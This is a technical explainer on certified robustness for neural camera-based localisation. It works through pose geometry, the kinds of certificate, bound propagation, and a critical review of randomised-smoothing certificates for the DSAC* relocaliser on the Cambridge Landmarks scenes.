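# Certified robustness of camera-based localisation under input perturbation

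## What a certificate for a camera-based position estimate says

Camera-based localisation estimates where a camera is and which way it points from a picture it has taken. This estimate, called a pose, consists of six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. Robots, cars, aircraft and augmented-reality headsets can use such estimates where satellite positioning is weak or missing, such as indoors or between tall buildings. Many recent estimators contain a neural network, and it is well documented that a change to the image too slight for a person to notice can greatly change the output of such a network.

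Work on certified robustness tries to rule out such failures by proof. A certificate for a localiser is a statement, proven outright or with a stated probability, that the estimate stays within given limits for every image in a given set. Published methods differ in the point the limits are set around, the set of images covered, and the kind of proof, so two certificates that both give a limit of half a metre can mean different things.

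### From image to pose

The geometry is common to all designs. In the pinhole model, light from a point in the world travels in a straight line through the centre of the lens and lands on a flat sensor. Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, write this with a matrix K, which holds the focal length and the image centre, and with a rotation R and a translation t, which express the pose. A world point V has camera coordinates (X, Y, Z) = RV + t. Multiplying by K and dividing by the depth Z gives the pixel:

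u = F·X/Z + u₀,  v = F·Y/Z + v₀

Here F is the focal length in pixels and (u₀, v₀) is the image centre. Take an image of 640 by 480 pixels with F = 800 and centre (320, 240). The corner of a road sign is 20 m ahead of the camera, 1 m to the right and 0.5 m below the line of sight. It appears at u = 800 × 1/20 + 320 = 360 and v = 800 × 0.5/20 + 240 = 260. If the camera moves 1 m to the left, X becomes 2 and the corner moves to u = 400. If the camera instead moves back 1 m, the corner moves only to u = 358.1. Judged from this point alone, a one-pixel error in u corresponds to an error of 2.5 cm in sideways position or about half a metre in distance. At 200 m, the same pixel error corresponds to 25 cm sideways, and the distance cannot be estimated usefully without other points.

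Localisation has to invert this equation. The most direct way is to have a network output the pose. Kendall, Grimes and Cipolla (2015), in *PoseNet*, trained a 23-layer convolutional network that takes a 224 by 224 pixel image and returns seven numbers, three for position and four for a quaternion, a standard encoding of orientation. It ran in 5 milliseconds and was accurate to about 2 m and 6° outdoors. The network does not contain the camera equation, so it has to learn any geometry it uses from training images. The same paper released Cambridge Landmarks, a set of street scenes that a pedestrian filmed with a phone, which researchers still use to compare localisers.

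In another design, scene coordinate regression, the network predicts the three-dimensional point in the scene that each pixel shows, as *ImLoc* (2026) describes. A geometric solver then computes the pose from the pairs of pixels and scene points, which is called the Perspective-n-Point (PnP) problem. A keypoint network does the same with a few chosen points, such as the corners of a runway. Because some predictions are always bad, *Can You Trust Your Pose?* (2020) and most later work run the solver inside a loop called RANSAC, which repeatedly draws a few pairs at random, computes a pose from them and counts how many other pairs agree with it, then keeps the pose with the most agreeing pairs. *DAC-MACE* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) runs two such searches of 256 trial poses each. A pair agrees with a pose if its scene point projects to within 6 pixels of its paired image position in the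 strict search, or within 10 pixels in the loose one.

The geometric solver makes position estimates much more accurate. In the comparison that Fan and colleagues compile for Cambridge Landmarks, the median position error, averaged over five scenes, is 267 cm for a 2017 version of PoseNet, 18.6 cm for a scene-coordinate method called DSAC\*, and 13.0 cm for their own system. A conventional pipeline that matches image features against a stored map of about 800 MB has an error of 10.8 cm.

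RANSAC makes robustness hard to prove, though, because it selects the best-supported trial pose. A tiny change in the image can change which pose is selected and make the output jump. *Visual Camera Re-Localization from RGB and RGB-D Images Using DSAC* (2020) replaces this selection during training with a random draw that favours better-supported poses, which makes the pipeline trainable end to end but also random. Randomised smoothing avoids the difficulty by treating the whole pipeline as a black box. It runs the pipeline on many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers.

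The remaining design needs an object of known shape in view, such as a stop sign or a standard runway marking. Ladner and colleagues describe the object as a set of flat polygons. Since the object's shape and the camera's parameters are known, the pinhole equation gives the image that any candidate pose would produce, and one can compare it with the image the camera took. The method can't estimate a pose without such an object in view, but the formula linking pose to image does not have to be learned from data. Ladner and colleagues use an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking full pictures at intervals, and reduce its output to a black-and-white image.

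### The statement and its tolerance

Nearly every certificate for a single estimate has this form:

for every x′ in P(x): d( f(x′), r ) ≤ ε

Here x is the image, P(x) is the set of perturbed images that the certificate covers, f is the estimator, r is a reference pose, d measures the distance between poses, and ε is the output tolerance. If P(x) contains all images within some distance of x, the certified radius at x is the largest such distance for which the statement holds. Each image has its own certified radius. A certificate covers every image in P(x), whereas a test covers only the images tried, so even a thousand passing images do not guarantee that the next one will pass.

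A classifier does not need a tolerance ε, because its label either changes or stays the same. A position estimate is continuous and nearly always shifts slightly when the image changes, so requiring no change would fail almost every useful estimator. Someone has to decide how much movement is acceptable. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) shows the contrast in an object detector, which outputs both a label and a box. The paper treats the label as a number and certifies it only if its upper and lower bounds coincide. For the box, it computes the worst box the bounds allow and checks whether that still overlaps the true box by more than a chosen threshold. For localisation, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 100 m by 100 m scene in which a user might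 accept deviations of up to 0.5 m.

Once the user has fixed ε, each estimate is either inside the accepted region or outside it, so tools for two-class classifiers apply again. Miri Rekavandi and colleagues prove that for a single output, with a required success probability of 50%, their radius for an unsmoothed regression model equals the known radius for a smoothed two-class classifier. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) similarly converts a tolerance on the pose into a permitted deviation for each keypoint, and then checks the keypoints as a classification problem.

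An image therefore has a different certified radius for each tolerance. The simplest bound in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) is R = σ√(log(1 + ε²/C)), where ε is the tolerance, σ is the strength of the noise that the smoothing adds, and C is the variance of the model's answers under that noise. With σ = 0.5 and C = 1 m², a tolerance of 0.5 m gives a radius of 0.24, a tolerance of 1 m gives 0.42, and one of 10 m gives 1.07. A user could thus report a large radius by choosing a tolerance that would be unacceptable for any vehicle.

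A single error measure for the whole pose must weight metres against angles, and there is no natural way to convert between them. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) note this need for weights in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, which measures the error of all six pose coordinates at once. Kendall and colleagues had the same problem in training, and found that the best weight on orientation lay between 120 and 750 for indoor scenes and between 250 and 2,000 outdoors. A certificate with one ε for the whole pose therefore means little without the weights, and separate tolerances for position and angle are easier to read.

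### Stability, accuracy and containment

The type of guarantee depends on the choice of r. If r = f(x), the estimate for the clean image, the certificate guarantees stability, meaning perturbation cannot move the estimate far from f(x). If r is the true pose p, the certificate guarantees accuracy. For a method that returns a set of poses S(x′), a containment guarantee means that p lies in S(x′) for every x′ in the perturbation set.

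Suppose an estimator always reports a position exactly 10 m east of the true one, regardless of any noise added to the image. Because noise never changes its estimate, it qualifies for a stability certificate with zero tolerance at any perturbation radius. However, it fails a 1 m accuracy requirement on every image. If it instead returns a circle centred on its estimate, the circle contains the true position only if its radius is at least 10 m.

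Zhang and Frank give a stability guarantee. They bound how far the output can move from the smoothed model's own clean prediction, and they point out that, when the output has no fixed limits, adding a constant to the model leaves this movement unchanged. The 10 m offset is such a constant. They measure from the clean prediction because it is available at run time and the true pose is not. They also object that earlier smoothing certificates, including that of Miri Rekavandi and colleagues, measure from the unsmoothed model's output, although the user deploys the smoothed model. The definition Miri Rekavandi and colleagues give can be read in two ways. Its formula measures distance from a value y attached to the example, while the text places the accepted region around f(x). On the second reading, it is also a stability guarantee and does not establish that f(x) was right.

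A stability guarantee implies an accuracy guarantee if the error of the clean estimate is known. If that error is *a* metres and perturbation moves the estimate by at most ε, the perturbed estimate is off by at most *a* + ε. Conversely, an accuracy guarantee of ε on a set that includes the clean image implies stability within 2ε, and a ball of radius ε around the estimate contains the true position. A test set can show how large *a* usually is, but its value for the image a moving vehicle is processing is unknown, so a stability certificate cannot be converted into an accuracy guarantee while the vehicle is moving.

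An accuracy guarantee therefore requires some knowledge of the world, which Santa Cruz and colleagues get from the known target. They require that, for every pose in a given region, the estimate computed from the image at that pose lie within a fixed bound of the pose. Their guarantee thus covers a range of possible camera poses, whereas a stability certificate covers altered copies of one image. The target must be fully visible, the real image may differ from the ideal one only within a pixel-noise limit, and poses that produce the same image must lie close together. The last condition is unavoidable. If two poses 3 m apart give identical images, any estimator returns the same answer for both, so it is wrong by at least 1.5 m for at least one of them.

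Containment handles such ambiguity better because a set can include both poses. Ladner and colleagues look for a set that is guaranteed to include the true pose, provided that this pose reproduces the observed image with at most a stated number of wrong pixels. The set of all poses would satisfy this trivially, so they prefer sets of smaller volume. A planner can check whether every pose in the set is safe. This is similar to the integrity requirements of aircraft navigation, which address position errors that exceed their stated bound without warning.

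### Which images the certificate covers

Most of the literature defines the perturbation set through a norm, which measures the size of the difference between two images. If an image is treated as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, the L∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any one pixel, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The same numerical limit allows very different changes under the two norms. In a 640 by 480 greyscale image, which has 307,200 pixels, an L2 limit of 0.5 lets an attacker change 25 pixels by 0.1 each, or every pixel by about 0.0009, which is less than a quarter of one step on the usual scale of 256 grey levels. An L∞ limit of 0.5 lets the attacker turn a black image mid-grey.

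Changes in weather or lighting rarely resemble noise that varies independently at each pixel. Brightening the whole image by 0.05 is a mild disturbance with an L∞ size of 0.05, but its L2 size is 27.7 because every pixel contributes, so a small L2 ball does not include it. A single parameter, the amount of brightening, describes this change far more compactly.

Camera movement also has few parameters, but it acts on pixels in a complicated way. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, define the perturbation set as all images that result when the parameters, such as the camera's angles, range over chosen intervals. For a flat scene, the images follow from a homography, the mapping between two views of the same flat surface. In their example of a traffic sign, turning the camera through 10° takes one pixel from black through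 white to grey. A norm ball large enough to contain all these images also contains a vast number that no camera movement could produce, which makes the bounds too loose to prove anything. Unlike a sign classifier, a localiser has a correct answer that changes when the camera really moves, so the reference r has to change too.

### Proof, probability and bounds

A deterministic certificate holds whenever its assumptions hold, while a probabilistic one guarantees its result only with a stated probability. In the definition that Miri Rekavandi and colleagues use, for every perturbed image within the radius, each output coordinate must fall in its accepted region with probability at least P. This probability is over the method's own random noise, and the attacker can choose any image within the radius. The definition applies to each coordinate separately, so if P = 0.8 for each of three position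 coordinates, the probability that all three fall in their accepted regions could be as low as 0.4. Sampling adds a separate uncertainty. Zhang and Frank's bounds are exact statements about the variance and gradient of the smoothed model, but a user has to estimate those quantities from a finite number of runs, with a chosen probability of error.

Deterministic methods have to bound the output of a network over infinitely many inputs. A toy example shows how. Let the only input be a change in brightness b between 0 and 1, and let the shift in the estimate, in metres, be

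y = ReLU(2b − 1) − b

A ReLU unit, the standard building block of these networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The clean image has b = 0 and y = 0, and the user tolerates a shift of 0.8 m. Bound propagation starts with the range of b and computes the range of each operation's output in turn. Since b lies in [0, 1], 2b − 1 lies in [−1, 1] and the ReLU output lies in [0, 1]. Since −b lies in [−1, 0], the sum y lies in [−1, 1]. The proof fails because these bounds allow a shift of 1 m, which exceeds the 0.8 m tolerance.

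The estimator is still fine, however, because y never leaves [−0.5, 0]. The output is −b below b = 0.5 and b − 1 above it. The calculation treated b as independent in the two terms, but reaching y = 1 would require b to be 1 in one term and 0 in the other. Splitting the input range limits how much the two values can differ.

| Range of b | ReLU(2b − 1) | −b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 to 0 | −0.25 to 0 |
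| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 to −0.25 | −0.5 to −0.25 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.75 to −0.5 | −0.75 to 0 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | −1 to −0.75 | −0.5 to 0.25 |

Over the four pieces, y stays within [−0.75, 0.25], so the tolerance of 0.8 m holds. Straight-line bounds are tighter than intervals alone. On the full range, the ReLU term never exceeds b, so y ≤ b − b = 0, which is the exact upper limit even without splitting. Splitting the range once at b = 0.5, where the ReLU switches on, makes y a straight line on each side, so both limits are exact.

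All of these bounds are sound because no brightness change in the range can produce a value outside them, even where they are looser than necessary. Soundness is harder to guarantee for more complicated functions. Durand and colleagues first fit lines to a pixel's value at sampled camera angles. Because a line may cross the curve between samples, they use a limit on how fast the value can change to calculate the largest possible violation, then shift the line by that amount.

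Given enough time, a complete verifier ends with either a proof or a counterexample. One way to build one is to keep splitting the input region until every ReLU unit is either on or off throughout each piece. A method that is sound but incomplete can also end with "unknown", as the toy calculation did before splitting. Completeness takes a lot of computation, since n undecided units can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. Ladner and colleagues cite the result that verifying certain properties of a network's output is NP-hard, and use sound enclosures instead. Santa Cruz and colleagues describe exact methods based on logical satisfiability as precise but hard to scale to large networks and inputs.

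The number of pieces that input splitting produces grows exponentially with the number of quantities that vary. Cutting each of the six pose numbers into ten intervals makes a million boxes, which a computer can work through in advance. Ladner and colleagues divide the pose space in this way before any image arrives. With 307,200 free pixel values, even cutting each one in two makes 2 to the power of 307,200 pieces. Splitting is therefore practical for brightness, camera angle and pose, but certificates against free pixel noise on large localisers have had to come from other methods, chiefly random sampling.

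## Smoothing a camera relocaliser on the Cambridge Landmarks scenes

Miri Rekavandi and colleagues used randomised smoothing to certify DSAC\*, the scene-coordinate method from the previous section, on three Cambridge Landmarks scenes. They proposed the experiment as a benchmark for certified regression in visual positioning. For each test image, they computed a radius within which the position estimate should stay inside a tolerance, with a probability the user chooses.

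### From a label to a position

The method builds on a 2019 result by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter for image classifiers. Add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value, run the classifier on many such copies, and return the most frequent label. If the most frequent label has probability at least p_A and the runner-up at most p_B, then no change to the image with an L2 size below

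R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the returned label. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.8) = 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.64. With only two labels, p_B is 1 − p_A and the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

A position has no runner-up. Three of the four authors had already dealt with this in an earlier paper, Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, by having the user name the competitor. The user draws an accepted region for the output and states the probability P with which an attacked estimate must still fall inside it. If p_A now denotes a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy of the clean image gives an accepted estimate, the radius is

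R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(P)).

With several output coordinates, the smallest of their radii counts.

The formula comes from a worst-case argument. Noisy copies of a clean image scatter around x, and those of an attacked image scatter around x + δ. The set of images on which the localiser gives accepted answers has probability at least p_A under the first scatter, but its shape is unknown. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the shape that loses the most probability when the scatter moves is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. The noise is Gaussian along δ, so this boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from x in the direction of δ. An attack of size r moves the centre of the scatter r/σ standard deviations towards the boundary, so the probability of an accepted answer is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). Setting this bound equal to P and solving for r gives the radius.

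With the Great Court settings of σ = 0.05 and P = 0.8, an image with p_A = 0.95 has a radius of 0.05 × (1.645 − 0.842) = 0.040. Raising P to 0.95 reduces the radius to zero, and raising it further makes the radius negative, because p_A for the clean image with noise added is then already below the required P.

This radius applies to a single run of DSAC\* on one noisy copy. Combining several runs should do better, by an amount that depends on the combination method.

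### Averages, trimmed averages and medians

Averaging the estimates from noisy copies gives a weak guarantee, because a single output can move the average arbitrarily far if outputs have no limits. Statisticians call this a breakdown point of zero. Suppose that ten noisy copies give ten estimates of the east coordinate, nine within a few centimetres of the right value and one 90 m away because RANSAC settled on a wrong pose. The average is then about 9 m off. The average is guaranteed to be accepted only if all ten outputs are accepted. If each is accepted independently with probability 0.95, this happens with probability 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60, so averaging reduces the guarantee from 95% to 60%.

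To make the average usable, *RS-Reg* assumes that the outputs have known limits, which in the Great Court test were −15 m and 85 m for every coordinate. It also widens the accepted region for the smoothed estimate by a "discount", so a tolerance of 5 m with a discount of 200% becomes 5 + 2 × 5 = 15 m. Without this widening, the accepted region for a clean estimate of 35 m ends at 40 m. In the worst case all accepted outputs are exactly at 40 m, and a single output beyond that pulls the average out of the region. With the region widened to 50 m, two of ten outputs can be at the far limit of 85 m, since the average is then 49 m. A third would raise the average to 53.5 m, which is outside the region.

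The trimmed mean uses neither the limits nor the discount. It sorts the n outputs for each coordinate, removes a fraction α from each end and averages the rest. With n = 10 and α = 0.35, αn is 3.5. If this rounds to 4, the filter discards the four lowest and four highest values and averages the middle two. Four wild outputs then do no harm, however far off they are, but five can if they all err in the same direction, because one of them survives the trimming.

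To turn this into a guarantee, let q be the probability that one run gives an accepted output, and let k be the number removed from each end. If at most k of the n outputs are bad, all the survivors lie between accepted values, and so does their average. This step requires the accepted region to be convex, which for a single coordinate means an unbroken interval. The probability of at most k bad outputs in n independent runs is

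I_q(n − k, k + 1) = Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j)(1 − q)ʲ qⁿ⁻ʲ.

The left-hand side is the regularised incomplete beta function, a compact way of writing the binomial sum on the right. The following values are for n = 10.

| Probability that one run is accepted | Guarantee for the plain mean, outputs without limits | Guarantee for the trimmed mean, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.9999 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.998 |
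| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.97 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| 0.60 | 0.006 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.38 |

Trimming helps only when single runs are good enough. At q = 0.5 the guarantee is worse than that of one run, and the break-even point is near q = 0.58. The trimming fraction also matters. In an example from Miri Rekavandi and colleagues with 50 samples and q = 0.9, a fraction below about 0.136 brings no improvement, while fractions of 0.15 and 0.2 raise the probability to 0.94 and 0.99.

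The improved radius follows by working backwards. To have the trimmed mean accepted with probability P, single runs under attack need only be accepted with some lower probability q\*, the value at which the beta function equals P. This q\* takes the place of P in the radius:

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(q\*)).

For n = 10, k = 4 and P = 0.8, the sum equals 0.8 at q\* = 0.673, and Φ⁻¹(0.673) = 0.449. In the example above, the radius rises from 0.040 to 0.05 × (1.645 − 0.449) = 0.060. With p_A = 0.95, a single run cannot be certified at P = 0.99, but the trimmed mean can, with a radius of 0.030.

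The figure of 0.060 assumes that 3.5 rounds to k = 4, but the paper defines rounding only as going to the nearest integer and does not specify how to round halves. With k = 3, the required q\* is about 0.76 and the radius is only 0.047. The paper cannot be rounding every half up, because its appendix also uses α = 0.45 with ten samples, where rounding 4.5 up would leave nothing to average. Rounding halves to the nearest even number, as many programming languages do, gives k = 4 in both cases.

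As α approaches one half, the trimmed mean becomes the median, which Chiang and colleagues used for their certified object detector. For a very large number of samples, the median is accepted whenever more than half of the single runs are accepted. Then q\* is 0.5, Φ⁻¹(q\*) is zero, and the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the two-label radius of Cohen and colleagues. In the running example, this radius is 0.082. By the half-space argument, an attack of size r also can't move the median beyond the percentiles Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) of the outputs on the clean image. For σ = 0.05 and r = 0.04, these are the 21st and 79th percentiles. If they are 30 cm apart, the user has a bound in centimetres without having fixed a tolerance beforehand, which is more useful for a vehicle whose tolerance changes from place to place.

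More trimming therefore gives a larger radius. But it makes the estimate noisier when there are no outliers to remove, because it leaves fewer values to average.

### The radius in grey levels

The paper does not give the units of its pixel values, which are needed to interpret the radius of 0.060. The conversions below assume one value per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Noise strengths between 0.05 and 0.1 make sense on this scale, where σ = 0.05 is about 13 of the usual 256 grey levels. On a scale from 0 to 255, such noise would be far below one level and would hardly affect the localiser.

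An image of 480 by 854 pixels has 409,920 values, so an L2 change of 0.060 spread evenly alters each value by 0.060/√409,920 = 0.000094, or 0.024 grey levels. Three colour channels triple the number of values, which reduces the change in each to 0.014 grey levels. If the noise is added after a preprocessing step that divides pixel values by their typical spread, say 0.25, the change in the original pixel values is four times smaller.

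The attacker can also concentrate the change, using the same budget to shift one pixel by 15 grey levels, or about 230 of the more than 400,000 pixels by one level each. Ordinary image handling easily exceeds this budget. For example, rounding a continuous image to 256 grey levels produces an L2 error of about 0.72, twelve times the radius.

The added noise is larger still. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 on every pixel has a typical L2 size of 0.05 × 640 = 32, more than 500 times the certified radius. In this example, DSAC\* gives an accepted answer on at least 95% of images with that much noise. The certificate covers only tiny changes because it must hold even when the whole perturbation lies in the one direction that the worst attack would use. Random noise spreads over all 409,920 directions, so almost none of it points in that direction.

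The certified radius is smaller for L∞ attacks, which are measured by the largest change to any one pixel. A change of at most c per pixel can have an L2 size of up to c√d, where d is the number of pixel values, so the L2 radius must be divided by √d to give an L∞ radius. Miri Rekavandi and colleagues give the general divisor, d^(1/2 − 1/p), for an Lp norm with p of 2 or more. Here the L∞ radius is again 0.000094. For images stored with 256 grey levels, no other image lies within that radius. The paper demonstrates its L∞ certificate on a function of two variables, where the divisor is 1.4, and its camera experiments use only L2 attacks.

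Stronger noise would enlarge the radius, but covering a change of one grey level at every pixel, which has an L2 size of 2.5, would require a σ of about 2.1 with the same p_A and P. That standard deviation is about twice the distance from black to white, and no localiser could find its position from such an image. This certificate therefore protects against an adversary who makes very small, carefully aimed changes, but not against rain, glare or a dirty lens. Miri Rekavandi and colleagues leave attacks on the meaning of the image to future work. Other researchers apply the noise to the camera's movement instead of its pixels, which leads to a different certificate.

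### Three scenes and their settings

The benchmark uses 1,633 test images from Great Court, King's College and St Mary's Church. The settings differ between scenes to cover various set-ups, but all three scenes use 100 noisy runs to estimate p_A and ten runs with α = 0.35 for the smoothed position. The table's two right-hand columns give the largest radius that any image in the scene could receive. This limit follows from the sample size and is worked out below.

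| Scene | Test images | σ | Tolerance | P | Limit, single run | Limit, trimmed mean (k = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Court | 760 | 0.05 | 5 m | 0.8 | 0.068 | 0.088 |
| King's College | 343 | 0.08 | 1 m | 0.8 | 0.109 | 0.140 |
| St Mary's Church | 530 | 0.10 | 5 m | 0.9 | 0.092 | 0.158 |

The scenes cannot be ranked by their radii because the noise, tolerance and required probability all differ between them. A larger radius at St Mary's Church than at King's College could result from the stronger noise or the five times larger tolerance, rather than from the church being easier to localise against.

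The tolerances are loose for this localiser. In the comparison by Fan and colleagues, DSAC\* has an average median error of 18.6 cm on Cambridge Landmarks, so the 5 m tolerance is about 27 times its usual error. The tolerance also applies to each coordinate separately, so an estimate that is 5 m off in all three is accepted even though it is 8.7 m from the centre of the region.

The main result is a curve for each scene showing the certified median error, which is the median score over the test set at each attack size r. An image's score is the distance between the attacked estimate and the reference position, plus a penalty of 150 cm if r exceeds the image's certified radius. In all three scenes, the trimmed mean gave a lower certified median error than DSAC\* without trimming at every attack size tested. Miri Rekavandi and colleagues attribute this both to trimming removing outliers, which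 improves the estimates themselves, and to the larger certified radii, which mean the penalty starts at larger attack sizes. They publish the curves as plots without a table of values.

The earlier experiment with the plain average had weaker results. Rekavandi and colleagues tested 120 of the 760 Great Court images, with 200 runs for p_A and noise of 0.025 and 0.05. Averaging lowered the error compared with the unsmoothed model but also gave smaller radii, which they attribute to the wide output limits. The later paper's clearest gain is that the trimmed mean reached nearly the same curve on Great Court without the 200% discount, with a tolerance of 5 m instead of the 15 m the average had needed.

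Some images received no certificate, or a negligible one. The paper's examples have difficult light, an awkward viewpoint or objects blocking the buildings. A human would also struggle to recognise the place in these conditions, so the radius could plausibly serve as a warning signal. The paper keeps negative radii in its maps instead of setting them to zero, and interprets large negative values as a sign that the user's requirements are too strict. It does not say how many of the 1,633 images received no guarantee, although that is the first figure one would need when considering the method for a vehicle on these streets.

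On 50 random Great Court images, using 10, 20 or 30 runs for the trimmed mean made little difference. A smaller α gave a slightly lower median error under weak attacks, since more values entered the average, while a larger α gave larger radii and a lower mean error throughout. A few terrible estimates can raise the mean error without affecting the median, so this pattern suggests that DSAC\* does produce such estimates under noise and that heavy trimming removes them.

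### How much the evaluation can show

The sample of 100 runs limits every radius, however stable the localiser is. Even if all 100 noisy estimates are accepted, the true probability of acceptance could be below 1. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way of bounding a proportion from a count, gives the lowest probability compatible with the data at the chosen confidence. At 75% confidence, this is 0.986, the solution of p¹⁰⁰ = 0.25. Since Φ⁻¹(0.986) = 2.20, the radius at Great Court cannot exceed 0.05 × (2.20 − 0.84) = 0.068 for a single run or 0.088 for the trimmed mean. One rejected estimate among the 100 lowers the trimmed-mean limit to 0.074.

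Every image with 100 accepted estimates receives this same maximum. Because the tolerance is many times the usual error, many images may well be at the limit, which would hide differences in their real robustness. The sensitivity tests are consistent with such a limit. Going from 50 to 100 to 200 runs raises the maximum for the trimmed mean from 0.074 to 0.088 to 0.101, and in the tests the number of runs changed the middle of the error curves but not the ends. With 10,000 runs, the maximum would be about 0.15 even at 95% confidence. More computation would therefore be an easy way to get larger radii, at least offline.

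A confidence of 75% is low for a safety claim, because the method may overstate p_A for up to one image in four, which at Great Court would be 190 of 760. When p_A is overstated, the proof no longer applies, although the certificate may still be true because the half-space argument assumes the worst case and the localiser may be more robust than that. Each of the three coordinates also has its own estimate of p_A, so the confidence that all three bounds hold together could be as low as 25%. *RS-Reg* shows in an appendix that the lower bound can lie above the true value at low confidence, and that this becomes unlikely at higher levels. Raising the confidence to 95% lowers the largest possible radius for the trimmed mean at Great Court from 0.088 to 0.072, which seems a modest reduction.

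The penalty for a missing certificate is harder to defend. Rekavandi and colleagues introduce it as an arbitrarily large value but then set it to 1.5 m, less than a third of the 5 m tolerance. If DSAC\* had no certificate for any image, the median score would rise by exactly 1.5 m and stay there. An image with a certificate and an error of 4 m scores worse than an image with no certificate and an error of 10 cm. Certified classification counts an image without a certificate as wrong. The equivalent here would be an infinite penalty, which would make the median infinite at the attack size where half the images lose their certificates. That attack size would be useful to know, but the published curves show it only indirectly, as a jump.

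There is a further problem with the name of the curve. For an image within its radius, the certificate guarantees an error of at most 5 m per coordinate with probability 0.8, and this only if the tolerance is centred on the truth. The curve plots a measured error, which is usually much smaller. The definition of the score covers all perturbations up to size r, but a finite number of runs can only try some of them, and the paper describes no search for the worst one. The low part of the curve is therefore an empirical result about the perturbations tried. Only the position of the jumps comes from the certificate. (The measured errors also include whatever errors the Cambridge reference poses have.)

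The same caution applies to the check on synthetic data. Miri Rekavandi and colleagues drew random perturbations within the certified radius at 25 points of a two-variable function. The trimmed mean of only five runs was accepted almost every time, above the required 80%. Random draws explore a plane quite well, but in a space of 409,920 dimensions they would almost never come near the worst direction, for the reason given above.

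The meaning of the maps of radii depends on whether the accepted region is centred on the estimate f(x) or on the true position, a question the previous section raised about the definition. The formulas in *RS-Reg* centre the region on f(x), while the error curves measure distance from the reference position. Miri Rekavandi and colleagues report, as an interesting finding, that all estimates away from the camera's path had negative radii. If the region is centred on the true position, this follows directly from the set-up, because an estimate 20 m off the path is far outside a 5 m region, so p_A is close to zero and the radius must be negative. A vehicle also could not compute such a radius on the road, since it would need to know its true position. If the region is centred on the estimate, the finding shows that badly wrong estimates are also unstable under noise. A vehicle could then use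 the radius as an alarm, which would be more useful than the certificate itself. I lean towards the reading centred on f(x) because the text of both papers supports it, but the maps alone do not settle the question.

Finally, P = 0.8 allows one attacked estimate in five to leave the region even when everything else holds. The guarantee applies to each image separately and does not cover a sequence of images along a route.

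### Using variance and gradient

The acceptance count throws away most of what the noisy runs reveal. An estimate 10 cm from the centre of the region and one 4.9 m from it both count as accepted. The certificates of Zhang and Frank use the estimates themselves. Their simplest bound, given in the previous section, needs only the variance C. The stronger ones add the gradient G of the smoothed model, which states how fast, and in which direction, the averaged output changes as the image changes. An attack of size R can then shift the smoothed prediction by at most

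√(C − σ²‖G‖²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + R‖G‖.

The last term is the shift that a linear model with this gradient would give. The first term bounds the deviation from that model. A steeper gradient accounts for more of the variance, leaving less for the deviation.

In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, C = 1 m² and a tolerance of 1 m, variance alone gave a radius of 0.42. With a gradient of zero, the radius rises to 0.54. It is 0.44 for a gradient of 1 m per unit of image change and 0.50 for a gradient of 2, the largest that this variance permits. Knowing the gradient never reduces the radius below the variance-only value. The radius is smallest at a gradient of about 1.7, where the two bounds coincide. The formula uses only the gradient's length, which helps in practice because estimating its direction among hundreds of thousands of pixel values would take far too many runs. For outputs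 with known limits, a further version also uses the mean and finds the worst case numerically.

Zhang and Frank compared this bounded version with the trimmed mean on two image tasks, estimating the rotation angle of handwritten digits and estimating a person's age from a photograph. They used 100 test images per task and chose the best noise strength for each method.

| Task | Tolerance | Mean radius, higher-order | Mean radius, trimmed mean | Images where the trimmed mean gave no certificate |
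|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit rotation | 10° | 0.210 | 0.120 | 6 of 100 |
| Age from a face | 6 years | 2.152 | 0.817 | 59 of 100 |

On the digits, the version without the gradient reached a radius of only 0.090, smaller than the trimmed mean's, so the gain comes from the gradient. On the faces, the trimmed mean still had the larger radius for 24 of the 100 images, by a small margin. The comparison uses a value of 0.9 for both methods, but this is the required probability of an accepted output for the trimmed mean and the statistical confidence in the estimates for the higher-order method. Changing either value would change the ratio between the radii.

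The paper also reports a measure that the Cambridge benchmark lacks, the share of test images whose predictions are both correct and certified at a given radius. No choice of penalty can improve this share. For digit rotation at a radius of 0.15, it is 95% for the higher-order method and 39% for the trimmed mean.

To test how loose its certificates are, the paper searches for the smallest attack that breaks the tolerance. On the 82 digits where the search succeeded, this attack was on average 3.4 times as large as the certified radius. For two of them it was smaller than the certified radius, which should be impossible if the bound is sound. The paper attributes this to sampling error. Its confidence intervals assume that the estimates of variance and gradient are normally distributed, which is only approximately true for a finite sample. Its convergence analysis indicates that the approximation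 is highly accurate from 10,000 runs upwards, but its age-estimation test used 5,000. The Clopper–Pearson bound behind the trimmed mean does not need this approximation and works with 100 runs.

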